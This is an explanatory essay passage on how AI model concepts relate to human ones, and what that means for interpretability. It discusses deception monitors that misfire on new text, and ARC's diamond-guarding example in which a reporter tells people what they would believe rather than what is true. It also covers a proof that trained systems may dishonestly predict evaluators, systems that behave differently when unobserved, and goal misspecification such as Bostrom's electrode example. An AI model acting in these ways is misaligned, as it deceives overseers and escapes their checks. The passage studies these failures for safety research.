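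Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the idea on a small Gemma model. They added a new word to its vocabulary and trained only the numbers that represent that word, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. To teach a word for short answers, for example, they used prompts that asked for an answer with the new word, each followed by a single-sentence answer. They tested seven kinds of answer, including short, flattering and wrong ones.

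The researchers measured how much of the gap between the model's usual answers and the training examples each method closed. The new words closed 92% of it on average. The researchers also asked the model what the words meant, had a second model summarise its replies, and used the summaries as instructions in place of the new words. The summaries closed 83% of the gap. The first synonym the model gave for each word closed only 25%.

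The results behind these averages vary widely. The description had more effect than the new word for wrong answers, and about the same effect for short answers. For frequent use of the word "like", the new word reproduced all of the difference, while the description reproduced only 32%. But this habit is easy to describe in English, so the model's failure to describe it doesn't show that English lacks the words.

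The researchers were surprised when the model suggested "lack" as a synonym for the word they had trained on single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" reduced the model's average answer from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and it also shortened the answers of another model, Gemini. They call "lack" a machine-only synonym because people wouldn't expect it to mean "brief". That may be right, but a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it meant an answer with something missing. Asking people to write one would test whether the synonym is only for machines.

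These seven concepts came from people, so the experiment can't show that models have concepts we lack. In a further experiment, which comes closer to showing this, the researchers trained a word for answers that Gemini would rate as more probable than the Gemma model's usual ones. Gemma produced such answers 28% of the time when given five examples in the prompt, and 67% of the time when given the new word. We can define this concept in a sentence, but few people could recognise which of two answers it applies to.

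*Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, Hewitt's short account of this work, adds that nobody yet knows when models can describe what they have learned from examples. They may be worse at it when the examples differ from ordinary answers in ways that have little to do with particular words.

### Could some concepts be beyond us?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call a concept "alien" if a model uses it and people could never understand it, even with good explanations. AlphaZero's concepts aren't alien by this definition, since the grandmasters seem to have learned them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no alien concepts matter to how neural networks behave, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong form of the principle is that people could understand everything important to a model's behaviour, given enough time and aids such as notes and computers. The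 weak form is that they could understand most of it.

They compare this to the fact that any general-purpose computer can simulate any other. Perhaps any mind above a certain level can likewise understand the explanations that any other such mind uses. They don't argue for the conjecture, and they leave it to others to define the level and decide how to measure "most". But they do argue that interpretability depends on the weak form, because researchers can't explain a model to people who can't understand most of its concepts.

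Hewitt and colleagues are less optimistic and expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as models surpass people at more tasks. They also doubt that people will ever be able to reason about adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that look meaningless to us but drastically change a model's response. This doesn't contradict the weak principle, since the gap can widen while people remain able to learn most of the machine concepts they lack.

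In 1974 Donald Davidson argued that if we can't translate any of what someone says, we have no reason to think they are using concepts at all. This argument is strong for a whole language but weaker for one feature of a model that we otherwise partly understand. If researchers found that the feature reappears across training runs, that the model's text predictions depend on it, and that swapping its value between inputs has consistent effects, they would have good evidence that it represents something, even if nobody could say what.

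Telling an alien concept from noise requires the same tests, since neither fits any label. A convincing example of an alien concept would be a feature that passes them and that another network can learn from examples, but that people can't learn to recognise even with long descriptions, plenty of practice and any tools they want. One such feature would count against the strong principle if it was important to the model's behaviour, though not decisively, because somebody might find a better explanation later.

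The weak principle is easier to test. Researchers could give people descriptions of a model's features, ask them to predict each feature's value on new text, and run the model with the predicted values in place of the real ones. The better the model still performed, the more of its behaviour the descriptions would have captured. Good results on models far better than people at the task would be the best evidence for the principle. If performance fell further with each more capable model, even after people had more training and better descriptions, that would be evidence against it.

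To test whether a new word is needed, one group of people could learn it from examples while another group reads the best available description in ordinary English. If the first group predicted the model's behaviour better on new cases, they would have learned something that the description left out. If both groups did equally well, the new word would only be a convenient abbreviation.

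## What depends on the answer

Two researchers could run every test on a feature, agree on all the results and still disagree about what it refers to, because one gives more weight to its causes and the other to its use. If nothing else depended on the answer, they could drop the question. Some philosophers suspect that many disputes about reference are like this, and that it is a mistake to draw larger conclusions from them.

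### Arguing from reference

In *The Flight to Reference*, Bishop and Stich (1998) criticise a type of argument in which a philosopher adopts a theory of reference, uses it to show that a term does or doesn't refer, and concludes that the thing in question does or doesn't exist.

Their main example concerns beliefs. Suppose our everyday psychology is badly wrong about what happens in our heads. Under a descriptive theory, nothing fits our description of a belief, so the word "belief" refers to nothing and there are no beliefs. The philosopher William Lycan leans towards a causal theory, under which "belief" refers to some inner state that we have mostly misdescribed, so beliefs exist. The two sides can agree about the psychology and still disagree about whether beliefs exist.

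Both sides need a principle to get from the word to the thing:

*something is a belief if and only if "belief" refers to it*

The two theories connect the word to different things, so at most one of them can satisfy the principle, even though the principle looks too obvious to need a defence. Each side therefore has to show that its own theory satisfies it, and Bishop and Stich know of nobody who has tried.

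Bishop and Stich make the same objection to Kitcher, who holds that Priestley sometimes referred to oxygen and so said true things about it. Kitcher suggested a comparison with the discovery of Neptune. Astronomers inferred an unseen planet from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus and worked out where to point a telescope. Bishop and Stich reply that Newton's physics, which was extremely well confirmed, supported both of these inferences, while Kitcher has no such theory to support the step from reference to truth.

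James Ladyman has added that philosophers' choice of which discarded terms count as referring looks arbitrary. Stich had found something similar when he asked people whether Democritus's "atoms" or Mendel's "genes" were the things modern science describes. He gave up after about a hundred responses because people agreed so little.

Cohnitz (2007), in *What is Wrong with Arguments from Reference?*, denies that these arguments are missing a step. If a descriptive theory is correct, "beliefs exist" means that something fits the description of a belief, which is also what it takes for "belief" to refer. The principle linking existence to reference therefore follows from the theory, and the same is true of a causal theory. The principle fails only if we interpret one half of it with a descriptive theory and the other half with a causal theory. The remaining dispute is over which theory of reference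 is correct.

This defends the argument's logic well, but it has an awkward consequence. Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, imagines someone who believes that conscious beings called Gremlins produce light, and who points at a window and complains that the Gremlins are hurting their eyes. To make sense of the complaint, we can take "Gremlins" to refer to light. If Cohnitz's principle applied to this kind of reference, Gremlins would exist. Bishop therefore distinguishes the sense of "refers" that helps us interpret a speaker from the sense that commits us to the existence of what the speaker described.

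Bishop also thinks philosophers can judge old theories without any theory of reference. They can list everything modern physics uses to explain light and ask whether each item is the ether. Cohnitz replies that they couldn't answer without some view of what "ether" would have referred to. Cohnitz is more convincing here, because philosophers who agree on all the physics still disagree about whether the electromagnetic field, which is on the list, is the ether.

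An interpretability researcher takes the same three steps: adopting a criterion for reference, finding that a feature refers to deception under it, and concluding that the feature will detect when a model is lying. Bishop and Stich are right that the last step needs its own support. But the researcher can start from what the label "deception" will be used for and ask which relation between the feature and deception would make the label suitable for that use. They don't need to find the one correct theory of reference first.

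### Detecting, steering and setting goals

A deception monitor needs to raise an alarm when there is deception and stay quiet otherwise. The descriptive criterion matters most here, with precision and recall measured on the kind of text the monitor will be used on. The feature doesn't have to be about deception, just as a smoke alarm can protect a house from fire by responding to smoke.

The invented "deception" feature did fairly well on its test passages, although it really responded to false statements. Suppose that a company uses it to monitor sales conversations, in which people rarely lie outright but often mislead with true statements or repeat errors in good faith. If the feature responds to each type of passage at the same rate as before, 1,000 passages might produce these results:

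| Type of passage | Share that activates the feature | Number | Expected alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie | 97% | 20 | 19 |
| Honest mistake | 79% | 200 | 157 |
| Misleading truth | 25% | 80 | 20 |
| Sincere truth | 0.7% | 700 | 5 |

The monitor catches 39 of the 100 deceptive passages, and only about one in five of its alarms is correct. The feature hasn't changed, but the label "deception" was accurate only for the original mixture of passages. Nothing in the monitor's output would reveal the problem.

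A feature's causes and uses matter to a monitor indirectly. If developers keep training the model, a feature that plays no part in its deceptions could stop responding while the deceptions continue. A feature the model needs in order to deceive would be a safer choice.

For steering, the functional criterion matters most, because the result depends on what later layers do with the feature. Someone who plans to increase the feature that activates on business competition but makes a model write about war needs a label that describes its effect on the writing. A wrong label can also lead a developer to target the wrong behaviour. Swapping the value of the invented feature labelled "deception" mainly changed whether the model judged a claim to be false. A developer who trusted that label might suppress the feature to make the model more honest, but this might leave the model as willing to deceive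 as before and worse at noticing other people's falsehoods.

Developers who rely on a feature's label to predict the effects of steering have to test it at the steering strength they plan to use, as well as on the same kind of text. Guo and colleagues' predictions held for weak steering but usually failed for strong steering, so a successful test with weak steering doesn't show that the label will predict the effects of strong steering.

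Goals require the closest match between a model's concepts and human ones. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation*, an essay on translating between human and AI concepts, describes a hypothetical system whose goal is to make as many diamonds as possible and whose concept of a diamond comes from judging which things are similar. The system uses all its resources to make whatever is easiest to produce and still resembles diamonds closely enough. The results fit the system's concept, but the person who set the goal wanted the same substance as the stones people already call diamonds.

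The causal criterion therefore matters most for stating a goal like this one. It ties the goal to the kind of thing in the samples, even if neither the person nor the system has described that kind correctly. Training can still fail to achieve what the developer wants, as it did when the neuron learned about snow instead of wolves. The criterion is also harder to apply to a goal like happiness, which may have no hidden nature for the samples to share.

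A label that is right only within its tested range is much more dangerous in a goal than in a monitor, because a system that searches for the best plan also tends to find the label's mistakes. Suppose a label is wrong about one plan in a million, and those plans get the highest scores. A random plan would almost never be one of them, but a system that compares ten million plans will find about ten and choose one.

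### What the model predicts and what people would say

Asking a model a question also requires shared concepts, because the answer has to be about what the questioner meant. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. ARC's report *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with an example of an AI that guards a diamond.

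One part of the AI, the predictor, takes in the camera's video so far and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show next. People watch the predicted video and approve plans that seem to keep the diamond safe. A plan that put a fake picture in front of the camera would seem safe. But to predict that picture, the predictor must have computed what would happen to the camera. So the developers add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal states and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer.

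Christiano and colleagues describe two things the reporter could learn. A direct translator converts the predictor's states into human terms. For example, the predictor might record what is at every point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as in the vault, in a robber's bag or abroad. The translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of those places it is in. A human simulator uses the predicted video to work out what a person watching it would believe.

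| Situation | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | No | No |
| A robber takes it after obvious tampering with the camera | No | No |
| A robber takes it after perfect tampering | No | Yes |

Nobody can label the last case correctly, so the training data contains only cases like the first three. The two reporters give identical answers on those cases, so they get the same score. If people sometimes label a case wrongly, the human simulator scores better, because it copies their mistakes.

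One way developers could try to favour the direct translator is to penalise complicated reporters as well as wrong answers, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think. But the translator gets more complicated as the predictor's concepts get further from ours, while the model of human thinking stays the same size. If the predictor described the world in terms of atoms or fields, the translator might be more complicated than the simulator.

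Another idea is to penalise reporters that rely on the last stages of the predictor's work. A translator can answer once the predictor has computed where the diamond is, whereas a human simulator seems to need the finished video. Christiano and colleagues found a counterexample to this too, in which a robber first tampers with the camera and will take the diamond only if nobody can find out. At that point the predictor hasn't yet computed whether the theft will happen, but it can already predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, so the human simulator can answer before the translator.

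Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of the difficulty in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if it is the most probable one according to the system's own model of the world. Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere. A training method that does not favor any of the systems that perform perfectly in training may then produce one that predicts the evaluator's verdict instead of an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that a system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under all conditions is dishonest.

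One example is a system that learns to judge whether computer code is correct. A human engineer labels the training examples, all correctly. The system may learn to recognise either correct code or code that the engineer would consider correct. The difference appears only when someone submits code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to find, which is when the system would be most useful.

The first result shows only that training may go wrong. It assumes that people and the system describe the world with the same variables, so a system can fail to report what it knows even if translation is not a problem.

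The proof covers training that depends only on behaviour, which is a reason to look inside the model. But a probe trained on human labels to detect "the diamond is there" has the same weakness, because it could find a feature for what people would believe. The descriptive criterion can't separate the two features on cases that people have labelled, but an intervention might. Suppose the predictor also predicts the reading of a scale under the diamond. Setting a feature for the diamond's presence to "absent" should lower the predicted weight. Setting a feature for people's beliefs to "absent" should make the model predict that the guards raise the alarm, without changing the predicted weight. This test doesn't require anyone to know where the diamond is.

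### How far apart are the concepts?

The translator's job would be easy if models and people mostly used the same concepts. The alignment researcher John Wentworth expects that they do, a view called the natural abstraction hypothesis. But in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), he gives the opposite view a probability of about 10–20% and describes what would follow from it.

In the extreme version, nobody can faithfully translate human concepts into the system's terms, perhaps because the translation would be too long to fit in the system. Developers then couldn't give the system human values as a goal, or even make it reliably follow instructions, since it couldn't represent what the instructions meant. Interpretability research would find only rough correlations that failed in new situations. A system with the goal of keeping "humans" around would use its own concept of them,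 and might replace us with something that took fewer resources and still fit that concept. Wentworth says that this version is oversimplified, and that the more realistic worry is a translation so long that developers would need great precision to get it right.

Wentworth attributes the pessimistic view to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who called AI "utterly alien on a staggering scale" in 2022. Yudkowsky's reply to the post was more qualified. He wouldn't be surprised to find thoughts about electrons in an AI, because AIs and humans both have to predict a world that contains electrons. He expects larger differences in concepts about action, and the largest in concepts that depend on the thinker's own workings, such as "easy to understand" and, he thinks, human values. This claim is more useful than the one from 2022 because researchers could check it by comparing how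 well labels fit features of each type.

Other readers of the post objected that language models can already discuss human concepts because they learned from our words. One asked how a system that didn't understand those concepts could understand the human world. Another argued that a system with completely foreign concepts couldn't learn about electrons from our books and would have to rebuild science through its own experiments, which would take a long time.

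Wentworth answered with the example of a system that models everything, including people, as quantum fields. It could pass an exam by simulating the grader and choosing the answers the grader would accept. It would predict our words perfectly without using our concepts in its own reasoning. The first reader then asked why the difference mattered if the system behaved just as well.

The best answer, from another comment in the discussion, is that predicting the person who approves or rejects its actions keeps the system's concept of approval accurate while that person is present. When nobody is checking, the system has to rely on whatever substitute it learned, which may match real approval only in the situations that training covered. The human simulator has the same problem, except that it answers questions instead of acting.

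The quantum system is only a thought experiment, since no computer could run it. For current models, the replies seem stronger than the extreme version of Wentworth's argument. The coffee feature that works in several languages is hard to explain if models share none of our concepts, and even Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours" translate into black and white with one multiplication. But researchers found these matches in cases where they could check the answer, so the matches are weaker evidence about concepts such as approval or harm in situations that people can't judge.

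### Understanding a concept and acting on it

Even a perfect translation might not affect what a system does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines an AI with the goal of making us happy, which decides to put electrodes in the pleasure centres of our brains. It may well understand that we didn't mean this. But its goal is happiness as defined in its code, so it would use its knowledge of what we meant only to help it reach that goal. *Mesatranslation and Metatranslation* concludes that developers gain nothing from a system's understanding unless the system's goal depends on that understanding.

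Safety depends on how a model uses its concepts as well as on whether it understands ours, so the reply that language models already know what we mean addresses only part of the problem. One of Wentworth's readers compares a model that imitates kindness to an actor, who can play a serial killer convincingly without really understanding the urge to kill. A model could likewise have an accurate feature for harm because it needs one to predict what people write, but not use that feature to choose its actions.

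Researchers can look for the difference by running the functional test on decisions as well as answers. Suppose a model has to choose between two plans for a user, one of which would harm them, and a feature labelled "harms the user" is active on the harmful plan. The researchers swap the feature's values between the plans, then ask the model which plan is harmful and separately let it choose one. If both the answer and the choice change, the model uses the feature for both. If only the answer changes, the model uses the feature to talk about harm, but there is no sign yet that the feature affects the choice. The model could still take harm into account through other features when it chooses.
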